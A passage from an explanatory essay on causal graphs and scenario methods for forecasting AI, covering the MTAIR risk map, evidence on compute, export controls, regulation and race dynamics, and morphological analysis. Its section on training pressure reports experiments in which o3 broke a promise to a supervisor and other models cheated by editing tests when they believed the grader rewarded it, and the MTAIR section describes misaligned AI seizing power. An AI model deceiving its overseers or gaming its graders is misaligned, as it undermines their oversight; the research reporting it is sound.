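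Another option is to collapse the whole loop into one point representing the state where it settles. Chip prices and orders might settle within weeks, for example, so a planner working in years could treat them as one parameter. *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) shows that an apparent same-time loop can be unrolled in a broad class of systems governed by differential equations, but notes that models with loops can still be well defined for a system in equilibrium. The risk is that the loop never settles, and for an arms race, whether it settles is often what the planner most wants to know. *Feedback, condensation and induced confounding* (2026) lists whether a loop settles among the facts that are lost when a modeller keeps only the equilibrium, along with the statistical link that a noisy loop creates between the parameters around it.

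### Eleven parameters in one loop

Causal loops appear even in short lists of parameters. In early 2025 Alvin Ånestrand, who writes a blog on forecasting AI, listed the 11 parameters he uses for scenarios and noted which of the others each one affects. Four concern research: capabilities, control (keeping AI systems from causing harm even if they try), alignment, and interpretability (the study of how AI systems work internally). The other seven are geopolitics, regulation, security, access to AI, public opinion, compute, and incidents.

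If a link to "all" the research parameters counts as one arrow per parameter, he describes 37 of the 110 possible arrows. Through these arrows, each of the eleven parameters affects every other, directly or indirectly, so none is simply upstream or downstream of the rest. Geopolitics and regulation affect each other directly, because governments in an arms race may avoid strict rules, and export controls change the race.

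Ånestrand still writes clear scenarios. In one, somebody leaks an advanced AI system from an American company and criminals use it for large-scale scams. The public is angry and demands better security at the companies, which makes later theft harder. The story runs from access to incidents, public opinion, regulation, security and back to access. It is easy to follow because it presents the loop as a sequence of events. The graph helps the planner notice other possible turns, such as a government that ignores the scams because it fears falling behind in an arms race.

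### The MTAIR map

The largest attempt at such a map for AI is probably the one by Clarke and colleagues. It has 26 main parameters, most of which contain smaller graphs. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), the project's summary report, describes it as an attempt to map the main hypotheses and disagreements about catastrophic risks from AI. The map extends an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, and draws on a literature review and discussions with experts. The team built it in software that can also hold probabilities.

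The map starts with inputs such as hardware progress, competition between developers, and analogies between AI and human evolution. These feed into parameters for how "high-level machine intelligence" (roughly, AI that can do almost any intellectual work) might arrive and how fast it would then improve. Other parameters cover whether training could produce a system with its own goals and whether various kinds of safety research will succeed. All of these lead to two main outcomes, which *Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence* describes in detail.

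In the first outcome, one AI project or coalition becomes powerful enough to overcome all opposition and uses that power disastrously. This could happen because its AI is misaligned, which in the model requires that high-level AI arrives, that nobody aligned it beforehand, and that developers can't correct it as they go. It could also happen with an obedient AI if the people in charge have bad aims.

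The second outcome is a loss of control in which no project dominates. Many AI systems might pursue poor substitutes for what people want, or misaligned systems might together take power from humans. In a third version, AI does what its users ask, but competition between the users destroys most of what they value. Solving alignment would therefore block only some of the paths to catastrophe.

The speed of progress is a common cause of misalignment and dominance in this map. Faster progress makes misalignment more likely because it leaves less time to notice and correct a misbehaving system. Faster economic growth after high-level AI arrives also tends to widen the leading project's advantage. Multiplying the average probabilities of misalignment and dominance from the map therefore underestimates the risk of both happening together. Suppose (with invented numbers) that fast and slow progress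 are equally likely, and that misalignment and dominance each have a 60 percent chance if progress is fast and 20 percent if it is slow. Each has a 40 percent chance overall, and multiplying these gives 16 percent for both together, but the correct figure is 20 percent.

The team uses an arrow from A to B to mean that information about A affects the probability estimate for B, whether or not A causes B. Some of the map's arrows are therefore not causal. For instance, the map uses the behaviour of organisms, companies and states as evidence about whether AI systems will seek influence, but AI systems would not change if companies became less power-hungry. A user tracing the effects of a policy through the map can rely only on the causal arrows, and so has to check whether each arrow is causal before following it.

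In *Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence*, the team also acknowledges treating loss of control as more binary than it can justify. That part of the map leaves out recovery from a temporary loss of control and worlds in which some AI systems are aligned and others are not. The second omission matters for policy because one hope is that aligned systems could help contain misaligned ones.

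*Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* calls long-term forecasts about AI extremely unreliable and acknowledges that experts disagree about both the structure of the map and the numbers. Experts may also mean different things by the same terms, so the team tried asking people to sort cards with AI terms into groups and explain their choices. The team also planned to include doubts about the model itself, such as whether its structure was right, and acknowledged that the map might turn out to be more useful than any probabilities added to it. That seems likely, because readers can use the map to locate a disagreement without trusting its numbers.

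### The objection from safety engineering

Convergence Analysis supports its doubts about such diagrams by citing safety engineering, which it says now relies more on complex systems theory than on tracing causes to effects. On this view, an accident can result from how many parts interact, even if each part works as intended, and looking for the chain that led to it misses how the system behaves. For example, several AI companies might each shorten their safety tests a little to keep up with the others until none of them tests enough, and no single decision would look like the cause.

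This is a strong objection to a single chain of arrows, such as the one from Taiwan to misalignment. It is weaker against a dated graph, which can show one company's testing in 2027 affecting another's in 2028, and so on. Causal diagrams also still have some support in safety engineering. NASA began assessing them in 2020, partly because its specialists had studied each risk separately, while astronauts face all of them at once.

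Another reply is that people who refuse to draw a graph still make causal assumptions. *Let's DAG in*, written for researchers who study animal behaviour, concedes that there is no one true graph unless all the causal relationships are well known. But it argues that a stated hypothesis is better than an implicit assumption, because other people can test or criticise it. *How to develop causal directed acyclic graphs for observational health research* similarly argues that a graph is easy for other researchers to scrutinise. This is a good reason to draw one, but it doesn't show that the graph will be accurate. Critics also find it easier to challenge an arrow in the graph than to notice a parameter that nobody thought of.

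Data can also be evidence against a graph. For any two parameters without an arrow between them, Pearl shows how to find other parameters that, once known, should make the two statistically independent. In the worked example, if incidents have no effect on regulation, then regulation should occur in 50 percent of high-capability worlds, with or without an incident. If it occurs in 70 percent of those with an incident and 50 percent of those without, the graph is missing either an arrow or another common cause.

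## What evidence supports particular links

A planner judging an arrow in a causal graph needs evidence of its direction and strength, and has to ask what else could have produced that evidence. The five links below appear in many AI scenarios, and the evidence for them ranges from controlled experiments to role-playing games.

### From compute to capability

The chain that starts with Taiwan's chips depends on the link between compute and AI capability. Few people doubt that more compute makes AI systems more capable, but the size of the effect determines how much a chip shortage would matter.

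Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, made one of the most useful estimates. AI models soon outgrow the benchmarks (standard tests) that people use to compare them, so Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale. On this scale GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. To find out how much of this came from compute, they used the formula

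C = k log F + b

where C is capability, F is the number of operations used in training, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. The number k measures how much extra compute helps. They estimated it by comparing small and large models from the same family, because these share algorithms and data. Across three families of Meta's LLaMA models, k averaged 0.168. Ten times the compute therefore adds about 0.39 units, roughly the difference between GPT-4o and o1-mini.

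Better algorithms and data are estimated to account for about 0.3 of the 0.55 units a year, and would have raised capability even with no growth in training compute. A shortage that froze training compute would therefore slow progress by a little under half. If automated AI R&D were 1.1 units away (an invented figure), it would take nearly four years to arrive under the freeze instead of two. But each LLaMA family contained only four models, and the estimated progress at fixed compute ranged from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year. With that range, automated AI R&D could take anywhere from 2.2 to 11 years to arrive under the freeze.

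In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, gives algorithms an even larger role, writing that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more.

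Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. This is consistent with his claim about algorithms, because researchers need compute to find better ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

By this formula, halving research compute would slow software progress by 27 percent, even with the same researchers. The exponents are assumptions, but it is hard to dispute that having less compute slows research on algorithms. More compute therefore increases capability partly by leading to better algorithms. The four-year wait was calculated assuming that algorithms would keep improving at the old rate, so it probably understates the delay a real chip shortage would cause.

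Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested the other causes of progress by training small models with different combinations of each year's public model designs and data collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given result 12-fold, and better designs reduced it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total reduction is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year, compared with Ho and colleagues' central estimate of sixfold a year.

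The gap has several possible explanations. Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ operations, ten million times fewer than 10²⁶. They also studied only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic improvements help more when a training run is larger. This would make small experiments underestimate progress at the frontier. It would also mean that, contrary to Ho and colleagues' formula, the contributions of compute and algorithms don't simply add up.

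Time series from the companies are closer to the frontier but harder to interpret. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki 2026), includes a record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham 2026) analyses the 13 models in that record for METR, which evaluates AI systems. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

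A sudden growth in the world's supply of chips is unlikely to have caused the steep fall in loss. You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. *gw's Shortform* (2026), another LessWrong thread, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research along with its spare compute. If so, much of the fall came from OpenAI catching up. AI systems that speed up research could also have contributed, and a single company's loss curve isn't enough to tell these causes apart.

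Pretraining loss also fails to capture much of a model's capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a program scores the model's outputs and training favours those that score well. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports METR's suggestion that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, which might explain why the loss broke its trend in 2026 but capability indices did not.

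The trend in those indices also changed earlier. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. But developers began to use more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more compute per answer within the same few months. Epoch AI also saw no acceleration in one of the four measures it checked. An apparent change in trend can also be noise. When Ho and colleagues tested their own detection method on artificial data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38 percent of the time.

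More training compute clearly speeds up AI progress, but how much is known only roughly. A planner could reasonably assume that freezing training compute would cut the rate of progress by about half, and by more if researchers also had less compute for experiments.

### From US export controls to Chinese capability

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Comparing Chinese AI before and after the controls doesn't isolate their effect, because ChatGPT appeared only weeks after the first rules and set off a worldwide rush of investment. Chinese models improved enormously over the next few years, so a simple comparison would make the controls seem to have helped them, whatever their actual effect.

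It is better to ask whether China's position changed relative to a country without controls:

effect = (China after − China before) − (US after − US before)

This assumes that the two countries would have progressed in parallel without the controls. That is doubtful, because American companies could buy chips that Chinese ones couldn't, and Chinese developers learn from American research and models. The US government also targeted China partly because it expected Chinese AI to advance, so China's path would probably have differed from America's even without the controls.

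Nvidia designed chips for the Chinese market that complied with the 2022 export controls, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used them to train the model that made it famous in early 2025. The 2023 controls banned those chips too, so DeepSeek's success is weak evidence about what happens once Chinese developers can no longer buy such chips.

Scarcity may have forced Chinese developers to become more efficient, as some people infer from DeepSeek's low training costs, but efficiency was rising everywhere. On Ho and colleagues' central estimate, a developer who matches a year-old model with a sixth of the compute is only keeping up with the trend. Scarcity would have to produce faster gains than that, but estimates of the trend range from 1-fold to 50-fold a year, so nobody could be sure of detecting the difference.

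The first link gives an indirect estimate of how much controls could achieve. If they left a Chinese developer with a tenth of the training compute it would otherwise have, its models would be 0.39 units less capable with k at 0.168. That gap is about eight months of progress at the frontier. With the lowest and highest values of k from the LLaMA families, it would be six and ten months.

The Centre for Future Generations described a US lead of less than a year as narrow. To create a full year's lead through training compute alone, controls would have to cut a Chinese developer's compute by a factor of about 26 (range 16 to nearly 100). A smaller cut would be enough if it also slowed research.

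Smuggling weakens export controls, to a degree that depends on how many chips get through. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 manages in training, a run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 29,000 chips for 100 days. A few hundred smuggled chips would hardly matter at that scale, but tens of thousands would. Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad. backslashN worries that Anthropic's low figures are bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. The same concern applies to export controls, because the less compute a strong model needs, the harder it is to block access to that amount.

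Export controls probably set back Chinese AI capability, more likely by months than by years. This estimate comes from how American models have scaled, so it is a prediction about China rather than an observation. In a causal graph, it would help to place the compute available to Chinese developers between the controls and capability. A planner could then enter smuggling and the rental of compute abroad separately, and distinguish a weak rule from a strong rule that people evade.

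### From incidents and public opinion to regulation

Laws have sometimes followed AI incidents quite directly. In 2023, students in Texas and New Jersey used AI to make fake nude pictures of their classmates. Some of the girls and their families campaigned for a law, and in 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish such pictures and requires platforms to remove them. The same year, after parents had sued chatbot companies over the suicides of teenagers, California required operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

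Other incidents led to less regulation. A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, and five years later Congress had not passed a law on self-driving cars. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a cloned voice of President Biden told them not to vote in the primary. The Federal Communications Commission ruled within weeks that an existing law on automated calls covered AI voices, but Congress passed no law on AI in elections before the vote that November.

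A law can also come without a prominent incident. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, well before ChatGPT. The cases above show that incidents can lead to laws, but not how often. Anyone who starts from a law and looks backwards will nearly always find some incident that seems to explain it. To estimate the strength of the link, a researcher would have to start with a list of incidents, chosen without knowing what followed, and count how many led to a law within, say, three years. The researcher would also have to count the laws that passed without a prominent incident.

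One rival explanation is that the law would have passed anyway. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the American drug industry since 1959, and his bill had stalled when news of birth defects caused by thalidomide reached the public in 1962. Congress passed a stronger version within months. The incident mattered a great deal, but it revived a bill that already existed. Another rival explanation is that more capable AI could cause incidents and regulation separately, as in the worked example of a common cause.

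Slow harms may have less effect than sudden ones. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) cites two historical cases. Death rates from car accidents took roughly a hundred years to start bottoming out, and social media went unregulated for over a decade while people blamed it for election interference and for harming young people's mental health. Players behaved similarly in a role-playing game about AI that Gruetzemacher and colleagues run. Those playing government roles mostly reacted to problems that had already appeared. Sometimes they took strong action on safety early in the game and then turned to other goals. AI decided a US presidential election in only a few games, near the end.

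The effect of public opinion is especially hard to isolate, because incidents often shift opinion, and part of an incident's effect then comes through that shift. The Take It Down Act passed almost unanimously, while SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill, faced strong opposition from much of the industry. Organised opposition may matter as much as the level of public concern, though two bills are far too few to establish this.

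Incidents seem to make narrow laws more likely, particularly when there are identifiable victims and a bill is ready. The influence matrix linked a misalignment incident to a much bigger outcome, a binding international agreement. Domestic laws about fake pictures or chatbots are weak evidence for this link, because such an agreement would require governments to restrict their own most powerful systems and trust their rivals to do the same.

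### From rivalry to safety effort

Scenario writers often assume that developers in a race will cut corners on safety. Intelligence Rising, a game run by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, lets people act this out. Players form four teams, which represent the US government, the Chinese government and two technology companies. In each turn, which covers about two years, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among projects, including safety research. Teams can act in secret. If a team deploys "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did, a dice roll helps determine whether the system is safe.

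The three facilitators ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours of play. In these games, companies talked to governments about the importance of safety but often neglected it themselves, then rushed to catch up on it just before deployment. In the few games with an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, defections were common. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying. No team delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitators explicitly offered the choice in almost every game.

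Even if every game had reached the choice and the games were independent, zero delays in 43 games would still be compatible with a chance of delay of up to 7 percent per game. That is fairly precise for a claim about players of Intelligence Rising, but the result is much weaker evidence about real companies, partly because of the game's rules. The game gives teams conditions for winning, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed it so that companies race ahead unless governments act first. Teams also often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn. A team that waited then would lose its last chance to win, whereas a real company could still release its product after a six-month delay.

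All 43 games also involved rivalry, so there are no games without it for comparison. To measure its effect, the facilitators could randomly assign groups to two versions of the game, one that rewarded teams for finishing first and one that rewarded them for a good joint outcome. If teams delayed deployment more often in the second version, the difference would be an effect of rivalry, at least within the game.

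The facilitators mostly observed young, educated people from Europe and North America who were already interested in AI, and none of these players risked a real company or country. The facilitators also designed the game, decided the results of many actions and wrote the paper. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the games, so they reconstructed much of the rest from memory. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems, and note that the facilitators regularly exchanged lessons, which makes their impressions less independent.

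Almost every game had at least one team that championed safety. In some games, players paused development before the most advanced AI arrived, which often prevented a catastrophe. The players' refusal to delay applied to deployment at the end of the game, when a team already had the system.

Two close rivals recently gave up some secrecy for the sake of safety. When Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures, he acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer view of the company's position, but he judged shared safety measures more urgent. He proposed that companies adopt common limits and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's figures. The exchange is only mild evidence against the link, because publishing a chart is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model, but it comes from real companies.

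Rivalry probably reduces safety effort on balance. The incentive is easy to understand, and players in the game acted on it. The strength of the effect outside the game is unknown. A planner should include some scenarios in which rivals cooperate on safety while still competing.

### From training pressure to misalignment

Competition can also affect how companies train their models. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Researchers can test at least part of that claim by experiment.

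A model trained by reinforcement learning might learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it expects the grader, the program that scores its outputs, to reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the second tendency reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

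Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the grader's preferences from those of OpenAI's leadership by changing what the model believed about each. They made two copies of the same model and trained each on a different set of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. The documents described what each party wanted but not how any AI system behaved, so the model had no behaviour to imitate.

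They then gave both copies a programming task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish only by breaking that promise. They did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from the same training run, which included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
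|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 percent | 24 percent |
| Late in training | 87 percent | 9 percent |

Changing the belief roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by nearly 70 in the late version. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

To check whether the late version was simply better at absorbing documents, Højmark and colleagues also planted beliefs about harmless matters of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. They set four parties against one another in pairs: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. Over four stages of training and 14 kinds of coding task, the model increasingly sided with the grader against each of the others, though the increase was clear on some tasks and small or uncertain on others. Its behaviour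 changed much less in pairs without the grader, which should have shown a similar increase if the model had only become better at absorbing documents.

Højmark and colleagues controlled beliefs about the grader, so they have strong evidence that these beliefs affected behaviour. Their evidence about the effect of training is weaker, because they didn't control the amount of training and only observed it at several points in one run. Something particular to that run, such as the tasks OpenAI chose, may have mattered more than reinforcement learning in general. To find out, somebody would have to repeat the training with different tasks or amounts of training.

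Two other models provide a little more evidence. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained them on coding tasks in which they learned to cheat by editing the tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Training increased reward-seeking in both models, but it had rewarded cheating, which developers normally try to prevent.

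Retraining a model on invented documents could also change it in unintended ways. Both sets of documents made the early version of o3 break promises less often than before, probably because they drew attention to honesty. The tasks were also mostly short, while the Centre's scenarios concern AI systems that do research for long periods with little supervision.

Of the five links, this one has the best causal evidence. An experiment showed that reinforcement learning can make a model act against its developers' wishes when it believes the grader would reward doing so. In the scenarios, this link usually leads to something much worse, such as AI systems that escape human control, and the experiment didn't test that step.

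### Ranking the kinds of evidence

Planners can rank evidence by how many rival explanations it excludes. An experiment ranks highest, because the researcher sets the supposed cause. It is followed by a *natural experiment*, in which something unrelated to the outcome changes the cause for some people but not others. If a fire at one chip factory delayed deliveries to some AI developers, a planner could compare them with the developers whose chips arrived on time. US export controls don't qualify, because the government aimed them at Chinese AI.

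Expert judgement ranks last as evidence because it adds no new observations. For example, in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies spend at most 15 percent of their compute on research into more capable AI. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (very rapid progress driven by AI improving itself) by a year. No company has operated under such a cap, so the estimate depends entirely on their model of how research works.

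| Rank | Kind of evidence | Example | Usual weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Experiment | Højmark and colleagues on beliefs about the grader | The setting may be small or artificial |
| 2 | Natural experiment | A factory fire that delays chips for some developers | Suitable events are rare |
| 3 | Time series | Cotra, Denain and Cunningham on pretraining loss | Several causes change at once |
| 4 | Historical analogy | Thalidomide and drug regulation | People choose the cases that fit |
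| 5 | Game | Gruetzemacher and colleagues on AI races | The rules may produce the result |
| 6 | Expert judgement | Larsen and Dean on a compute cap | Other experts may disagree, with no way to settle it |

The order is only a starting point. Patel and Han ran a proper experiment, but Ho and colleagues' comparison of much larger models may be a better guide to the strength of the compute link at the frontier. A forecaster with a good record on similar questions may also deserve more trust than a game.

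Secrecy can weaken any kind of evidence. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had unusual access to the company and could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's judgement for much of the assessment, even where that judgement rests on good data.

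Several pieces of evidence make a stronger case when they have different weaknesses. Comparisons within model families and researchers' knowledge of how they use compute in experiments both support the compute link, and an error in one needn't affect the other. The 43 games, however, had the same designers and largely the same rules, so a flaw in the game could have distorted all their results in the same direction.

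## Combining states into scenarios

Evidence about the link between two parameters helps a planner judge which of their states go together, but a scenario needs a state for every parameter. A planner who picks these states by instinct may only describe futures that already seemed likely. A more systematic approach is to start with every possible combination of states and give a reason for each one removed.

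### Morphological analysis

*General morphological analysis*, a method proposed by the Swiss-American astronomer Fritz Zwicky, combines states into scenarios in four steps. The planner lists the states of each parameter, forms every combination with one state per parameter, rules out the combinations that contain an incompatible pair of states, and groups the rest into a few scenarios.

Each new parameter multiplies the number of combinations, while the number of pairs of states grows much more slowly. Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, calculates that nine parameters with four states each give 262,144 combinations but only 576 pairs. A group can check all 576 pairs, and each pair it rules out removes every combination that contains it.

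Ritchey distinguishes three reasons for ruling out a pair, with examples from his own projects. In a study of Swedish bomb shelters, logic excluded one pair because building "only in the largest cities" contradicted giving everyone the same quality of shelter. In a Japanese study of disasters, experience excluded pairing earthquakes with prevention, since nobody can yet stop an earthquake. Swedish fire chiefs ruled out giving specialised equipment to crews without the training to use it, which was possible but which they thought was bad policy. Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, warns planners to use exclusions of this last kind with care and label them clearly, because readers may otherwise mistake a preference for a fact.

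In most models, 1 to 10 percent of the combinations survive. Ritchey expects more to survive in scenarios about the distant future, where people can confidently rule out very little.

### From 32 combinations to five

The British scenarios from 2023 are a small example, starting with only 32 combinations. The Government Office for Science tested each outcome against every other and dropped the combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative.

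A vote can leave out futures that the consistency rules would allow. GO-Science scored its finished 2023 scenarios from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty, and none scored above 3 for global cooperation. This may have been deliberate, since the office avoided futures that were largely benign. But governments could cooperate closely and still end up with a bad outcome, for example by agreeing on a safety standard that turns out to be inadequate. A ministry could not use the 2023 scenarios to test a policy against that possibility. The 2026 edition partly fills the gap with Augmented Growth, where cooperation is one of the highest-scoring uncertainties.

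Planners can guard against such gaps when they choose the final scenarios. *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning* describes a procedure that looks for the smallest set of highly consistent combinations that together include every state of every parameter. This requirement would have put the high-cooperation outcome in at least one of the British scenarios.

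### From 15 million combinations to four

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, began with a much larger set. Four of their 14 parameters have four states and ten have three, which gives

4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 combinations.

(They count 47 states, but the numbers they multiply add up to 46.) Reading one combination a second would take 175 days.

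To combine the states into four scenarios, Kilian and colleagues surveyed people with varying levels of expertise who work on AI or its risks. They received 79 completed surveys on how likely each state was and 42 on how much impact it would have. They then averaged the ratings of two states at a time. Artificial general intelligence, for instance, had an impact of 0.74 and a "competitive takeoff" 0.50, so the pair scored about 0.6. A clustering program sorted 1,120 such pairs into groups with similar scores. The program's user sets the number of groups, and the researchers chose four.

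The procedure did little to check whether the states in a scenario fit together. Kilian and colleagues removed redundant and logically inconsistent pairs, but they had told respondents to rate each state independently, and averaging two independent ratings doesn't show whether the states are compatible. Two states can both have a high impact and still be very unlikely to occur together.

Their most severe scenario, Emergence, shows the problem. It combines a sudden leap in AI capability with an arms race, and places the breakthrough in East or South Asia. Respondents had rated the impact of development in the Asia-Pacific region at 0.66, compared with 0.20 for the United States and Europe, which probably explains why the region ended up in the scenario with the other high-impact states. This grouping is not evidence that a sudden leap is more likely in Asia. The four scenarios give a reader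 a range from mild to severe, but a planner shouldn't treat them as the result of eliminating all but four of 15 million possible combinations.

### From 512 combinations to 210

The Centre for Future Generations took the more usual route with the 512 combinations of its nine yes-or-no parameters. It published four rules, which exclude any future with:

- no automated AI R&D and no scalable alignment;
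- a clear front-runner, a narrow US lead over China and no multilateral safety agreement;
- powerful open-weight models and inadequate guardrails against misuse;
- an escalating US–China rivalry and no automated AI R&D.

It is possible to count the survivors without listing them, because the rules divide the parameters into separate blocks. No rule mentions economically useful agents, so both states remain. Open-weight models and guardrails have four combinations, of which three remain. The front-runner, the US lead and the agreement have eight, of which seven remain. Automated R&D, alignment and rivalry also have eight. All four with automated R&D remain, but only one without it does, for a total of five. The number of surviving futures is therefore

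2 × 3 × 7 × 5 = 210,

or 41 percent of the original 512.

The rule about alignment excludes futures that are possible but that the Centre considers unimportant. The Centre argues that alignment matters less without automated R&D, because AI systems would probably be less capable. That would justify ignoring the alignment parameter in those futures, but the rule instead deletes the ones where alignment is unsolved and keeps the ones where it is solved. Of the 210 surviving futures, 42 lack automated R&D, and this rule and the one about rivalry ensure that all 42 have solved alignment and no escalating rivalry. A planner who compared them with the other 168 might conclude that slow AI progress makes the world safer, even though the rules guaranteed that result. It would be better to give alignment a third state, "not relevant", as Ritchey does when none of a parameter's existing states fits.

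The front-runner rule removes a contradiction only if the front-runner is American. With a Chinese front-runner, both parameters can be "yes", because an American developer that is behind still counts as less than a year ahead. But the explanation published with the rule describes a narrow lead as the United States being *at least* a year ahead. Under that definition, the rule would remove scenarios with an American front-runner, where the two parameters fit together best.

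The Centre wrote the scenarios for European officials, who would probably want to consider a Chinese front-runner. A single parameter could replace the two that can contradict each other, which would remove the need for a rule to prevent contradictions. It would have four states: one American developer is a year ahead of everyone, several American developers are a year ahead of China, a non-American developer is a year ahead of everyone, or none of these.

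The explanation and the coding of the rule about open-weight models appear to contradict each other. The Centre says it left out futures without large-scale misuse of such models in order to concentrate on those with it. But the combination it lists for exclusion is open-weight models = 1 and guardrails = 0. A zero means that the guardrails are not sufficient to prevent large-scale misuse, so the rule as coded removes the misuse cases and keeps the others. Checking the total would not reveal the mistake, because 70 futures with open-weight models remain whether or not the rule is corrected.

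The team probably applied the rule it intended and misstated it in the write-up. In Decentralized Mayhem, one ending in the finished set, developers rush to build closed models to counter AI-driven cyberattacks.

Even the corrected rule has a drawback. The Centre acknowledges that powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse are not unlikely, but says it left out this combination because misuse is more relevant to policy and to keep the number of scenarios manageable. Suppose a government used the remaining scenarios to decide whether to restrict open-weight models. Every scenario with powerful open-weight models would also include large-scale misuse, so the restriction would look good wherever it applied. The government would never see a case in which it gave up the benefits of open models when there was no large-scale misuse to prevent.

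Only the rule about rivalry is mainly a claim about how the world works, namely that governments won't give AI a high enough priority until it automates research. But the expectation of automated research could alone lead both governments to launch big projects years earlier. The British office's 2026 set includes a somewhat similar future, Open Frontier, in which geopolitical conflict disrupts supply chains and slows AI progress, cooperation is poor, and AI systems speed up AI research without fully automating it.

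### Grouping what remains

Reading 210 futures is also impractical, so the Centre's team grouped them. It looked for situations that a policymaker could not safely ignore, such as a US–China contest in which research is automated, the American lead is narrow and there is no treaty. Of the 210 futures, 24 fit that description. The team then asked whether the remaining differences, such as the availability of open-weight models, would change what a policymaker ought to do. If not, it merged those futures into others.

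This produced ten narratives, which the team reworked into the five published scenarios after comments from outside experts. Some of the changes added distinctions that the grid could not capture. In the first drafts of Arms Race, for example, competition led to acute conflict. Some of the experts suggested that the rivals might settle into a long standoff instead, so the team wrote both endings. None of the nine parameters distinguishes a war from a standoff, so the same combination of parameter values could have led to either ending.

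### Cross-impact balance

Morphological analysis usually treats a pair of states as either allowed or forbidden. But several weak influences can together make a state hard to sustain, even if no single pair is impossible. *Cross-impact balance*, a method developed by Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart, adds up these influences. It was used to select the five German energy scenarios from about 14 million combinations.

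Experts score how strongly each state of one parameter promotes or restricts each state of another, often from −3 to +3. As in an influence matrix, they score only direct effects, but here the scores belong to particular states and have signs. Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, gives the total score of state l of parameter j as

θⱼ(l) = Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l)

Here zᵢ is the state that parameter i has in the scenario, and C is the experts' score for the effect of that state on state l. A scenario is consistent if, for every parameter j and every alternative state l,

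θⱼ(zⱼ) ≥ θⱼ(l)

In other words, the rest of the scenario must not favour a different state of any parameter over the one it has.

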